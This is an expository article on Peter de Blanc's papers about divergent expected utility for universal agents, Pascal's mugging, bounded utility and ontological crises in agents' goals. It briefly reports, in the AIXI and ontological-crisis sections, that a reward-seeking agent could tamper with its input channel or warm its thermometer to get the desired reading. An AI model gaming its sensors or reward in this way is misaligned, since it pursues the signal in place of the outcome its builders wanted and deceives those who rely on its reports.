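# Peter de Blanc on divergent expected utility and ontological crises

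## Who Peter de Blanc is and the ideas his papers assume

Peter de Blanc is a mathematician who wrote three short papers about idealised agents, which are systems that choose actions to reach a goal. In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) and its sequel, *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009), he proved that for some agents the standard way of ranking actions fails, because the sum it requires has no finite value. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), he asked how an agent can keep its goal after it discards the model of the world in which its programmers defined that goal. The papers assume some knowledge of decision theory, the theory of computation and AIXI, a theoretical agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter designed.

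### Working life

De Blanc earned a degree in mathematics at Temple University and won the Copple Award for Excellence in Mathematics in 2006, according to his biography on the Lifeboat Foundation's *Advisory Board* page. He came across the work of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2003 and ran a blog, Space and Games. The institute, a nonprofit founded in 2000, became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in January 2013, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

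The 2007 paper lists only the address of Temple's mathematics department. The 2009 paper lists the same address, with a note from de Blanc that he wrote it in association with the institute, and the 2011 paper lists only the institute. His title there in February 2011 was research fellow, according to interview notes by Holden Karnofsky (2011) of the charity evaluator GiveWell. "Research associate" does not fit a paid job, because *A brief summary of recent happenings at the Singularity Institute* (2011) describes the research associates as unpaid.

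In *AGI/FAI Theorist for Hire*, an undated post on the discussion site LessWrong, de Blanc wrote that the institute had let him go after he missed the deadline for a software demonstration at the AGI-11 conference, and that his job would soon end. The post almost certainly dates from 2011, because according to Karnofsky's notes he was still preparing for the conference that February, and he is missing from the institute's staff list of that December. One of the projects he hoped to pursue next was a paper on more realistic models that theorists could use as they use AIXI.

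### Expected utility and sums that settle

A utility function assigns each possible outcome a number for how good it is for the agent. An agent that is unsure which hypothesis about the world is true can still compare actions. For each action, it multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the utility the action would yield if that hypothesis were true, then adds up the products. The total is the action's expected utility, and the agent takes the action with the highest expected utility.

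The total always exists when there are finitely many hypotheses, but it may not when there are infinitely many. An infinite sum converges if its running total approaches a finite number, and otherwise it diverges. Suppose hypothesis n has probability 1/2^n, so that the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 1. The table shows the running total when the utility of hypothesis n is n and when it is 2^n.

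| n | Probability | Term, utility n | Running total | Term, utility 2^n | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 2/4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 3/8 | 1.375 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 4/16 | 1.625 | 1 | 4 |
| 10 | 1/1024 | 10/1024 | 1.988 | 1 | 10 |

After N terms, the first running total is 2 − (N + 2)/2^N, which approaches 2. The second is N, which grows without limit.

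Both utility functions are unbounded, meaning that each takes arbitrarily large values, so unbounded utility does not by itself cause divergence. Divergence depends on whether the utilities grow faster than the probabilities shrink. With a bounded utility function, expected utility cannot diverge. If no utility is larger in size than some number M, then neither is the expected utility, because the probabilities add up to 1.

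A sum can also diverge without approaching infinity. If hypothesis n has probability 2^−n and utility (−2)^n, the terms alternate between −1 and +1, and the running total alternates between −1 and 0. The total has no finite or infinite limit, so the expected utility is undefined.

Infinite expected utilities become a problem when the agent has to choose between actions. Suppose a second action yields one unit more than the first under every hypothesis. If the first action yields n, the expected utilities are 2 and 3, and the agent takes the second. If the first yields 2^n, both expected utilities are infinite, so the agent cannot use them to rank the actions, even though the second is better whichever hypothesis is true.

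### Computable hypotheses and the Solomonoff-like prior

The example above uses hand-picked probabilities and utilities. De Blanc's theorems concern an agent with a much richer set of hypotheses, and this richness makes the utilities grow faster than the probabilities shrink. Each hypothesis is a function that describes how the environment responds to the agent. In the 2007 paper, the function takes a whole number from the agent and returns a whole number. In the 2009 paper, it takes all of the agent's actions so far and returns the next perception.

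A computable function is one that some program can calculate, but not every program finishes. For example, a program might take a whole number n and try 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on until it finds a number whose square is n. It stops at 3 if n is 9 but runs forever if n is 10, so the function it calculates is partial, meaning that it has no value for some inputs. A program that doubles its input always halts, so its function is total. De Blanc needs total functions for his environments because they return a perception in every cycle.

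Anyone can number all the programs in a programming language, but no general method can identify the total ones, which halt on every input. De Blanc worked around this in 2009 by numbering every program and imposing a condition only on the total ones. There must be a computable rule that assigns each program i a fraction ρ(i), and if program i is total, the agent's probability for the function it calculates must be positive and at least ρ(i). For the other programs, the rule may return anything. The agent's probabilities may themselves be impossible to compute, as long as they have this computable lower bound.

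In his example of such a prior (the probability distribution an agent starts from), program i has the weight 1/2^i. He removes the programs that are not total and calls the sum of the remaining weights O. The probability of a function is the sum of the weights of the total programs that compute it, divided by O. If programs 3 and 5 both double their input, they contribute 1/8 + 1/32 = 5/32 to the doubling function before the division. Since O is at most 1, dividing by it never lowers the result, so a function computed by a total program i has probability at least 1/2^i. The i-th binary digit of O is 1 exactly when program i is total. No program can compute O, because it could then also tell which programs are total.

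De Blanc describes priors of this kind as "Solomonoff-like", after Ray Solomonoff, who proposed a universal method of prediction in 1964. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) presents Solomonoff's method as a weighted mixture of all predictors that a program can approximate from below. Some of these predictors stop producing output partway, so their probabilities for the next symbol add up to less than 1. No algorithm can filter them out. The mixture keeps them, but de Blanc's example excludes them by definition.

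De Blanc's weighting and the usual Solomonoff weighting also differ in how strongly they favour short programs. The Solomonoff weighting halves a program's weight for every extra bit, so a ten-bit program gets 1/1024. If one numbers all bit strings from short to long and applies de Blanc's 1/2^i, a ten-bit program has a number of at least 1024 and gets at most 1/2^1024. De Blanc's argument covers both weightings because it depends only on the positive computable floor.

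### AIXI

AIXI combines a prior of this sort with a goal. Hutter introduced it in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* in 2000. According to the *AIXIjs* page on Hutter's website, the informal question behind it is what would count as rational behaviour if computation were no obstacle.

The agent and its environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. AIXI starts from an interactive version of Solomonoff's mixture, which covers every environment in a very wide class, and revises its probabilities as percepts arrive. It then follows the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions based on the history so far. The discount factors give later rewards less weight, and their sum is finite.

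Wyeth and Hutter give an example of such a calculation. An agent can choose action 1 for a reward of 1, or action 2 for a reward of 2, but action 2 has a one-half chance each time of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The reward in cycle t is multiplied by 1/2^t. An agent that always chooses action 1 has the value 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1. An agent that always chooses action 2 collects the reward in cycle t with probability 1/2^t, so it has the lower value 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + ...) = 2/3.

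In this formulation, AIXI's expected utility cannot diverge. Its percepts, and therefore its rewards, come from a finite set, and the discounts have a finite sum, so its total utility is bounded. The divergence de Blanc describes is a risk for an agent with beliefs as broad as AIXI's and an unbounded utility function.

A different complaint about AIXI as it stands is that its goal refers only to its input channel. The LessWrong post *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI* concludes that, given the chance, AIXI would tamper with the channel to observe good things instead of making good things happen. Wyeth and Hutter widen the class of goals by replacing the reward sum with a general utility function, but they define it on the history of actions and percepts, so it still does not refer directly to the outside world.

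### What a utility function is about

De Blanc had discussed this in a 2009 LessWrong post, *The Domain of Your Utility Function*. He called a utility function perception-determined if it depends only on the signals a mind receives from the world. Pleasure minus pain fits this definition, but the number of living humans does not.

The post replies to an argument that only perception-determined functions are possible. According to the argument, the outside world can affect a person's decisions only through that person's state of mind. The person must therefore be evaluating states of mind, and a choice between outcomes can only be a choice between anticipated experiences. On this view, someone who claims to be willing to die for others must expect a satisfaction in their last moments that outweighs the rest of their life.

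De Blanc doubted the psychology of that last step. He suspected, though he admitted he had no good reference, that brains register joy and pain by something like tally marks and cannot count high enough. His main reply was about the logic. A person weighing a plan imagines the futures it might lead to, and each imagined future contains an imagined later self. The whole calculation takes place in the person's present mind, so its inputs need not come from the minds of those later selves. The present mind can instead count the people in each imagined future, or the people with ice cream cones, and use that number as the utility. The defenders of the argument had confused the mind doing the calculation with the imagined minds inside it.

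A commenter gave a case that distinguishes the two views. In it, your best friend is dying. Pill A cures him but leaves you convinced for life that he died. Pill B lets him die but convinces you that he is well and living on another planet, and occasionally gives you pleasant hallucinated conversations with him. The commenter presumed that you would choose pill A. If you would, you care about your friend and not only about believing that he is well.

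Several commenters were not persuaded. One pointed out that a function determined by perception, such as the number of paperclips in one's field of vision, is coherent, but de Blanc had only denied that utility functions must be of this kind. A better objection is that an agent has only sense data, so it must reconstruct the world from its perceptions before it can apply a utility function to the world. On this view, the functions of the world that it can calculate are a subset of the functions of perception.

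As stated, the objection confuses the perceptions an agent has already had, which are its evidence, with the perceptions each future would bring, which are what a perception-determined function scores. A stronger version starts with an agent that has a fixed prior and a utility function V on states of the world. For every complete history of actions and percepts, let U be the average of V over the worlds that fit that history, weighted by the agent's probabilities. As long as these averages exist, every policy has the same expected U as expected V, so an agent that maximises U acts exactly like one that maximises V. This holds in the pill example too. A history in which you gave your friend pill A and then believed him dead has a high U, because the earlier part of the history includes what you knew about the pill.

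This seems right as a claim about behaviour, and it means the pill case refutes only functions like pleasure minus pain, not those that take the whole history into account. V is still necessary, though, because U is calculated from V and the agent's probabilities, and a different prior would give a different U for the same V. A programmer who wants an agent to care about living people has to specify that goal before any averaging can begin.

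In 2011 a commenter noticed that de Blanc had advised Daniel Dewey on a paper that included perception-determined utility functions, and asked whether he now agreed with them. De Blanc replied that he still did not think such a function describes human values well. The same commenter had earlier suggested that people used these functions in AI theory to prove theorems, citing Hutter's website and a page on de Blanc's own blog as examples.

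In de Blanc's 2007 paper, utility depends on the number the environment returns. In the 2009 paper, it depends on the infinite sequence of perceptions. De Blanc called this perhaps the most philosophically questionable assumption he had made, and compared it to assuming that a person cares about perceiving family and friends rather than about the family and friends themselves. By 2011 he had dropped the assumption, because a reward signal is only a proxy for the changes in the world that an agent's builders want, and turned to goals defined on the states of a model. The averaging argument does not extend the 2009 theorem to such goals, because the theorem requires the utility function U to have a computable lower bound that takes arbitrarily large values, and a U built by averaging over an uncomputable prior may have no such bound.

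## The proofs that expected utility diverges, and the dispute over what they show

### The 2007 theorem

In de Blanc's 2007 paper, the agent has tried finitely many inputs to the environment function and knows the answers to those. It now wants the expected utility of an input k that it has not tried. This is the sum, over every hypothesis f about the environment, of the probability of f times U(f(k)), where U gives the utility of each possible answer. The theorem is that the sum does not converge under these conditions:

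- The hypotheses include every total computable function that agrees with the known answers.
- The agent's probabilities for these functions have a positive computable lower bound, as in a Solomonoff-like prior. Call each program's bound its probability floor.
- U has a utility floor, meaning a computable function that takes values of arbitrarily large size and is never larger in size than U.

An unbounded computable U meets the last condition because it can serve as its own lower bound. A bounded U always gives a convergent sum. So a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities exactly when it is bounded. The theorem does not cover inputs the agent has already tried, because the agent knows what those yield.

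### The proof

The terms of a convergent sum must shrink towards zero. De Blanc shows that infinitely many terms of the expected utility sum have size at least 1, so the sum does not converge.

De Blanc starts by defining B(x) as the largest number that any of the programs 0 to x returns on input k, ignoring programs that never halt. B resembles the Busy Beaver numbers, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962. For any total computable function f, B(x) is greater than f(x) for infinitely many x. If it were greater only finitely often, adding a large enough constant to f would give a total computable function F that is greater than B everywhere. By Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem, a program can use its own number in its calculations, so some program m ignores its input and returns F(m). But B(m) is at least as large as the number program m returns, so B(m) ≥ F(m), which contradicts F being greater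 than B everywhere.

De Blanc next turns large values of B into hypotheses. For each program n, he constructs a program G(n). On inputs the agent has tried, G(n) returns the known answers. On any other input, it runs program n on k and, if that returns a result r, tries 0, 1, 2 and so on until it finds an answer whose utility floor has size at least r. The search always ends because the utility floor is unbounded. If U(y) is y and program n returns a million, G(n) returns a million on every new input. So whenever program n halts on k, G(n) is a total function that fits all the data. For each j, some program u among the programs 0 to j returns B(j), so G(u) yields a utility of size at least B(j).

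The last step compares these utilities with their probabilities. One can write down G(n) without running program n, and so can compute its probability floor for every n. Let q(j) be the largest reciprocal of these floors for n from 0 to j, rounded up. Since q is computable, B(j) is greater than q(j) for infinitely many j. For each such j, G(u) has probability at least 1/q(j) and utility of size greater than q(j), so the product of the two has size greater than 1.

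De Blanc's proof, as written, has two small gaps. First, if program n never halts on k, G(n) is not total, so its floor may be zero and have no reciprocal. Leaving out every n whose floor is not positive fixes this, and it never removes a program u that the proof needs, because G(u) is total. Second, the proof does not show that infinitely many values of j lead to infinitely many distinct hypotheses. They do, because B(j) grows without limit, so the utilities do too, and each hypothesis yields only one utility on input k.

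The recursion theorem also allows a shorter proof. For each number m, there is a program that returns the known answers on tried inputs. On a new input, it computes its own probability floor and returns an answer whose utility has size at least m and at least the reciprocal of that floor. If the floor is not positive, it returns 0. This program always halts, so its floor must be positive, and its term in the sum has size at least 1. Different values of m give infinitely many such hypotheses. A computable penalty on extravagant hypotheses can never be steep enough, because a program can compute the penalty and return an answer with enough utility to offset it.

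Comparing two new inputs by their difference under each hypothesis does not restore convergence. The contributions from G(n) cancel, because it returns the same answer on every new input, but a small change to G(n) makes it return the enormous answer on one input and 0 on the other. The same proof then gives infinitely many differences of size at least 1.

### Repeated interaction and four ways out

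The 2009 paper extends the result to an agent that acts repeatedly, as AIXI does, and ranks policies by the utility of the infinite sequence of perceptions they lead to. Because a program can read only finitely many of those perceptions, de Blanc requires a program that reads an initial segment of the sequence and, when it halts, returns a lower bound on the utility of every continuation. If these lower bounds grow arbitrarily large, he calls the utility function computably unbounded from above.

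The proof has to find an opening stretch with a guarantee of at least m, even though the program may run forever on some stretches. In the first version of the paper, the search runs the program for one step on every stretch before running it for two steps on any of them. There are infinitely many stretches, so the search never finishes its first round. De Blanc fixed this in the revised version by searching through a single list of all pairs of a stretch and a number of steps, which reaches every pair eventually.

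The divergence comes from hypotheses in which the agent's perceptions do not depend on its actions. Each such environment repeats the perceptions so far, continues with a sequence that guarantees a huge utility, and then repeats one perception forever. Every policy receives the same perceptions from it, so the expected-utility sum diverges for every policy. If utility is computably unbounded from above, the expected utility of every policy is either undefined or plus infinity. If it is computably unbounded from below, the expected utility is either undefined or minus infinity, and if both hold, it is undefined.

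De Blanc lists four ways out:

- Use a utility function that is not perception-determined. The theorem then does not apply, and convergence depends on the function.
- Use an uncomputable utility function.
- Consider fewer hypotheses than all the computable environments.
- Use a bounded utility function, which he says may be the simplest approach.

De Blanc's example of an uncomputable utility function is the Kolmogorov complexity of the perception sequence, the length of the shortest program that produces it. This function is unbounded, but it has no unbounded computable lower bound. He states that every policy has finite expected utility with this utility function.

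That is true for the prior he uses as an example, at least for computable policies. Environment number i has weight 1/2^i and produces a sequence whose complexity is at most a constant plus about 2 log i, so the sum converges. It is false for the usual Solomonoff weighting, which penalizes length much less. Some environments output a whole number with L binary digits and then only zeros. A program needs about L bits for the number and 2 log L bits to mark its length, so all the environments for a given L together have a weight of at least a constant times 1/L². At least half of them have a complexity of L − 2 or more, so they contribute at least a constant times 1/L to the expected utility. The sum of 1/L over all L diverges. An uncomputable utility function can therefore have an infinite expectation even though the theorem does not cover it.

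### Objections to the assumptions

Phil Goetz tried to refute the 2007 theorem in a LessWrong post, *A simple counterexample to deBlanc 2007?* He gave hypothesis i the probability 3/4^i and capped its answer at 2^i. With U(n) = n, the expected utility is then at most 3 × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ...) = 3. But he had chosen the hypotheses himself, and the theorem requires all the computable functions that fit the data. One commenter asked him to take his fourth hypothesis and change its answers on every input the agent had not tried. Both functions fit the data equally well, so an agent that includes the old one must include the new one too. Goetz conceded. He had also noticed that his example would work if an agent could give zero probability to hypotheses with nothing in their favour, which is de Blanc's third way out. One such hypothesis is that the laws of physics fail on a single day in October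 2011.

A more serious objection in the same discussion was that the result is an artefact of the computable probability floor. The floor must return a number for every program, even if nobody can tell whether the program is a meaningful hypothesis. Another commenter suggested dividing each probability by the utility, so that hypothesis n with utility u has a probability proportional to 1/(2^n × u) and adds only about 1/2^n to the sum. The reply was that program n may never halt, leaving no u to divide by, but the floor must still return a number.

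The reply shows that such a prior breaks de Blanc's condition, but not that the prior is impossible. One can construct such a prior by numbering the total programs, giving the n-th a weight of 1/2^n divided by 1 plus the largest absolute utility it yields on inputs 0 to n, and scaling the weights to add up to 1. Every computable hypothesis then has a positive probability, and every input has a finite expected utility, because from the k-th term onwards the terms for input k shrink at least as fast as 1/2^n. So the critic was right that the floor is essential.

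The remaining question is whether a sensible agent should have such a prior. Any prior that depends only on program length, including Solomonoff's, has a computable lower bound. The alternative prior depends on the agent's utilities, so two agents with the same evidence could disagree about the facts because they want different things. This looks like a serious problem for meaningful belief, though it is not a contradiction.

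Another critic proposed a case in which utility is the number of 1s before the first 0 in a sequence of random bits. This utility is unbounded, but the probability of getting exactly n 1s before the first 0 is 1/2^(n+1), so the expected utility is 1/4 + 2/8 + 3/16 + ... = 1. The calculation is correct, but the case does not meet the conditions of the 2009 theorem, because de Blanc requires every computable environment to have positive probability and fair coin flips give every individual infinite sequence probability zero. An agent with the coin-flip prior is certain that the coin is fair, so even after a thousand 1s in a row it assigns probability 1/2 to the next bit being 0. If it moved even a millionth of its probability to a Solomonoff-like prior, its expected utility would become infinite.

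Some readers thought the setting too abstract for everyday decisions, in which people know a great deal about how the world works. De Blanc replied that the setting allows any finite amount of background knowledge. The proof supports him, because its hypotheses give probability 1 to everything the agent has observed, and by Bayes' rule those observations cannot make the hypotheses less probable.

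A commenter on Goetz's post dismissed the subject as fantasy mathematics because nothing much will matter after the heat death of the universe. Another replied that a calculation that diverges at infinity may already cause problems at a point reachable in practice.

### Pascal's mugging

Eliezer Yudkowsky described such a finite problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), after discussing a variant with de Blanc and two others in the summer of 2006. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. In Donald Knuth's arrow notation, 3^^3 is 7,625,597,484,987, and 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents made of that many threes. 3^^^^3 is far larger still, but a short program can compute it, so a prior that penalises only program length cannot make the threat improbable enough to ignore. An agent that multiplies probabilities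 by utilities hands over the money unless some other improbable outcome happens to outweigh the threat. Yudkowsky thought this was the wrong answer but could not satisfactorily explain why.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the problem into a dialogue, *Pascal's mugging*, in which the mugger assures Pascal that his powers are "strictly finite" and Pascal hands over his wallet.

The mugging and the divergence theorem describe different failures. A mugger exploits one huge payoff. The expected utilities of paying and refusing may both be finite, so the agent can compare them, but paying comes out higher. Divergence can occur without a mugger, and it leaves the agent without a usable value for any new action, including ignoring everyone.

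Any bound on utility prevents divergence, but only a low enough bound prevents the mugging. If all utilities lie between 0 and M, a threat with probability p can change the expected utility by at most p × M. With a bound of 10^30 and a probability of 10^−20, this maximum is 10^10 units, which may be far more than five dollars are worth.

### Utilities over outcomes

In the comments on Goetz's post, a reader cited a warning from LessWrong's wiki that people sometimes misread de Blanc's paper. According to the warning, nobody had shown that an agent with unbounded utility over outcomes is inconsistent. The theorem concerns perceptions, and it may not generalise far, because few people's goals depend on perceptions alone. The reader objected that utility over outcomes reduces to utility over perceptions. But the averaging used in this reduction may produce a function that lacks the computable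 lower bound the proof needs.

Kaarel Hänni's unfinished draft, *The trouble with unbounded utility functions*, gives an argument in which utility doesn't depend on perceptions. Hänni assumes that the universe runs on a computer and that each additional happy life adds the same amount of utility. For each number m, one possible program contains all the agent's past observations, calculates m↑↑↑m (again in Knuth's notation), and simulates that many happy lives. The program needs a constant number of bits plus about log m bits to specify m, so its prior probability is roughly a constant divided by m. The number of lives grows vastly faster than m, so the expected utility sum diverges.

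The log m estimate ignores the bits needed to mark where m ends, but including them would only change 1/m to something like 1/m², which doesn't affect the argument. The argument also requires distinguishing the computer's workspace, where it calculates the number, from the part that counts as the real universe. Hänni thinks this assumption is probably unnecessary. He also considers a leverage penalty, which would lower the probability that a single agent's choice affects a vast number of others. He suspects that it works only if moral worth depends on being an agent, since otherwise a program could fill its universe with beings who matter but make no choices.

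In *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, Paul Christiano considers preferences between lotteries without using priors, computability or even utility functions. He assumes dominance, the principle that replacing every prize in a lottery with something better makes the lottery better. Suppose the prizes are worth 0, 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on. Getting any one of them for certain is then worse than a coin flip between 0 and the next prize up. Now take a lottery that pays 0 with probability 1/2, 1 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8, and so on, and replace each prize with the corresponding coin flip. The new lottery pays 1 with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, 3 with probability 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8, and so on, and pays 0 with the remaining probability of 1/2. This is the original lottery, so dominance implies that the lottery is better than itself.

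Unbounded losses make the problem worse. Suppose a lottery pays +1, −3, +9, −27, … with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, …. Pairing +1 with −3, +9 with −27, and so on gives groups that contribute −0.25, −0.5625, … to the expected utility, so every group is worse than nothing. Leaving +1 on its own and pairing −3 with +9, and so on, gives contributions of +0.5, +0.375, …, so every group is better than nothing. An agent that judges a lottery by its parts must conclude that this one is both worse and better than nothing.

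Christiano's result assumes that the agent has preferences over every lottery, including those with infinitely many prizes. Several commenters rejected this assumption and argued that unbounded utility is acceptable as long as extreme outcomes are unlikely enough for expected utility to converge. That defence fails for computable unbounded utility functions under a Solomonoff-like prior, and one commenter gave a short argument for this that does not use B. A program can pick n with probability 1/2^n and then search for an outcome with a utility of at least 2^n. Its expected utility is infinite, and Solomonoff's mixture gives it a positive weight. Christiano replied that his own beliefs about how many happy people there might be already diverge in this way.

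### The case for and against a bound

Christiano thinks giving up unbounded utility is by far the easiest way out, but he doubts that anyone is free to do so, because unbounded utility is a claim about what people want. A passage that came up in the discussion of his post makes the same objection: "The utility function is not up for grabs." Its author loved life "without limit or upper bound".

A bound does have strange consequences. Suppose n billion good lives have a utility of 1 − 1/2^n, and 100 billion people are living well. The agent would refuse a 1 in 2^100 risk of losing them all in exchange for any finite number of further good lives. Without a bound, though, an agent would trade a near-certain good future for a minute chance of a sufficiently better one. Ignoring small probabilities avoids that trade, but Christiano objects that mixing lotteries can then push an outcome's probability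 below the cut-off and reverse the agent's preference. He thinks the most appealing option for someone committed to unbounded utility is to stop representing uncertainty with probabilities, which would require a new theory of decisions.

Recent formal models of universal agents build in a bound on utility. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) introduces an agent that predicts its total reward over a fixed number of steps, rounded down to one of the values 0, 1/M, 2/M and so on up to (M − 1)/M. The survey *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still uses the reward-maximising AIXI as the upper limit of machine intelligence.

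Wyeth and Hutter allow much more general utility functions but require them to be continuous, meaning that a long enough initial part of a history determines its utility to any desired precision. If there are finitely many actions and percepts, every continuous utility function is bounded. For the same reason, a utility function computable in de Blanc's strict 2009 sense is bounded if there are finitely many possible perceptions. His theorem still covers discontinuous functions, such as the number of 1s before the first 0.

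Wyeth and Hutter must also decide how to treat hypotheses that stop making predictions. One option is to treat the missing probability as a chance of death and assign utilities to histories that end. The other is to treat it as ignorance and use the lowest expected utility among the probability distributions that fit. The second method always gives a finite value if utilities are bounded, but can give an infinite one if they are not.

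They require continuity because a bound alone does not guarantee that a best policy exists. In their example, an agent receives a single reward of 1 − 1/t, where t is the step at which it first takes a certain action. The reward is never more than 1, so every policy has a finite expected utility. But the agent always does better by waiting one more step, and if it waits forever it gets nothing.

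## The 2011 paper on ontological crises

### An agent that outgrows its goal

Suppose a programmer tells an agent to keep a region of space at a particular temperature. The agent knows only classical physics, so the programmer writes a utility function that calculates the temperature from the movement of atoms. Later the agent replaces classical physics with quantum physics. Atoms are not clearly defined objects in a quantum model, and the model may not contain them at all. The agent can therefore no longer supply the atomic movements that the utility function needs as input.

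In his 2011 paper, de Blanc uses "ontology" for the model an agent uses to predict and evaluate the results of its actions, and "ontological crisis" for the problem of translating a utility function from an old ontology to a new one. Until the agent solves this problem, it can predict what its actions will do but cannot tell which results are better. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, credits de Blanc with being the first to define the problem.

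The programmer cannot wait and write the utility function for the final ontology, because assigning utilities by hand requires understanding the states, and perhaps nobody will understand an ontology that an agent has learned from experience. Forbidding the agent to change its ontology would avoid the crisis, but de Blanc thinks such an agent would not be very powerful.

Another way to avoid the problem is to define the goal over percepts, as AIXI does, since the set of possible percept sequences stays the same whatever the agent comes to believe about physics. De Blanc rejects this because a signal is only a proxy for the state of the region. An agent that wants a certain thermometer reading, for example, can get it by warming the thermometer. Averaging a goal about the world into a goal about histories, as described earlier, doesn't help either, because the agent needs the utility of every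 world it considers possible, including the quantum ones, to take the average.

### How the translation works

De Blanc's method applies to what he calls finite state models. At each step the agent acts, and the world enters a state that depends on the action and the previous state. The agent's sensors then output a symbol that depends only on the new state. Chance may affect both the new state and the symbol, and the agent never observes the state itself.

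Tables of probabilities describe everything about such a model except where it starts. Each action x has a transition matrix T^x (x is a label, not an exponent), whose columns stand for the current state and whose rows stand for the next state. The output matrix A has a column for each state and a row for each sensor symbol. Every column in these matrices is a probability distribution, so its entries add up to 1.

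The translation uses a map φ that gives each state of the new model, O₁, a probability distribution over states of the old model, O₀. The new utility function, U∘φ, gives each new state the average utility of the old states, weighted by these probabilities. If φ matches a new state to an old state worth 10 with probability 0.7 and to one worth 0 with probability 0.3, the new state is worth 7.

Each new state's utility is an average of the old states' utilities, so no new state can be worth more than the best old state or less than the worst. A bounded utility function therefore stays bounded. But if the agent discovers something better than anything in its old model, it cannot give that discovery a higher utility.

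To choose φ, de Blanc sets three requirements:

- φ should depend only on the structure of the two models, so the names of the states make no difference.
- If the models are isomorphic, φ should be an isomorphism. That is a one-to-one matching of states that preserves every transition and output probability.
- If the models are nearly isomorphic, φ should nearly be an isomorphism.

De Blanc argues that the third requirement matters in practice because both models describe the same reality, so they should resemble it and therefore each other.

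To measure how close φ comes to an isomorphism, he adds a second map, φ⁻¹, from old states to new ones. Despite its name, it need not be a true inverse. The two maps should let each model simulate the other, an idea he takes from bisimulation in computer science. Two systems are bisimilar if their states can be paired so that each system can match every move of the other and end in paired states.

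De Blanc needs only an approximate version. To predict the effect of an action x in the new model, one translates the current state into the old model with φ, applies the old model's transition matrix T₀^x, and translates the result back with φ⁻¹. The product φ⁻¹T₀^xφ should be close to the new model's own matrix, T₁^x. In the other direction, φT₁^xφ⁻¹ should be close to T₀^x.

He measures closeness with the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a true distribution P and an approximation Q, this is the sum over all outcomes i of P(i) × ln(P(i)/Q(i)). It is zero if the distributions are identical and infinite if Q gives no chance to something that P considers possible. If P is certain of one outcome, the divergence is −ln q, where q is the probability Q gives to that outcome. For two matrices, D(P‖Q) adds up the divergences of the columns, and the method chooses φ and φ⁻¹ to minimise this total:

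Σₓ D(T₁^x ‖ φ⁻¹T₀^xφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀^x ‖ φT₁^xφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

In both the PDF and the HTML version, the paper's formula has φ⁻¹A₀φ and φA₁φ⁻¹ where it should have A₀φ and A₁φ⁻¹. The longer products are generally undefined, because A₀ turns states into sensor symbols and φ⁻¹ translates only states. In the corridor example below, φ⁻¹ has four columns and A₀ has three rows, so φ⁻¹A₀ is undefined. The correct products appear in the text just before the formula, where the goal is for A₀φ to be close to A₁ and A₁φ⁻¹ to be close to A₀.

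### Four squares that turn out to be five

De Blanc tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and stays put if it tries to walk through an end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares.

De Blanc thinks the agent should still go to the right end. One might also defend standing one step short of it, though less naturally, because the corridor is longer than expected. Any other answer seems wrong to him.

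He searched for the two maps by hill climbing, which starts from random numbers and keeps making small changes that improve the total. The search can get stuck where no small change helps, and it found several such places, so he ran it ten times and kept the best result. The first table gives φ, and each column shows how one new square divides among the old ones.

| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
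|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The second gives φ⁻¹, with a column for each old square.

| | Old 1 | Old 2 | Old 3 | Old 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New 1 | 1 | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0 |
| New 2 | 0 | 0.715 | 0 | 0 |
| New 3 | 0 | 0.270 | 0.283 | 0 |
| New 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.715 | 0 |
| New 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

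If an agent on new square 1 moves right, φ translates its position to old square 1, the old model moves it to old square 2, and φ⁻¹ puts it on new square 2 with probability 0.715. In the new model, the agent reaches new square 2 with probability 1, so this case adds −ln 0.715, or about 0.34, to the total.

φ⁻¹ is spread out because an agent can walk onto the middle square. If old squares 2 and 3 always mapped to new squares 2 and 4, the old model would assign zero probability to the step from new square 2 to new square 3, and the total would be infinite.

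With these maps, one can translate any goal that assigns a number to each square. De Blanc reports only the first of these:

| Goal | Old utilities | New utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Stand at the right end | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| Stand on the second square from the left | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0.503, 0, 0 |
| Get as far right as possible | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 2.494, 3, 4 |

The method fully preserves the right-end goal, but this is an easy case because the agent's sensors identify the right end in both models. The second goal is harder because the second square in the old corridor was both one step from the left end and two steps from the right end, and in the new corridor those are different squares. The method assigns the middle one about half the utility.

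An agent that can walk freely still goes to the second square, where the utility is 1. The middle's utility of 0.503 matters when the agent has to take risks. If it is offered a gamble with a 40% chance of the second square and a 60% chance of an end, it prefers to stay in the middle, because the gamble's expected utility is only 0.4. A programmer who had meant "one step from the left end" would want it to take the gamble.

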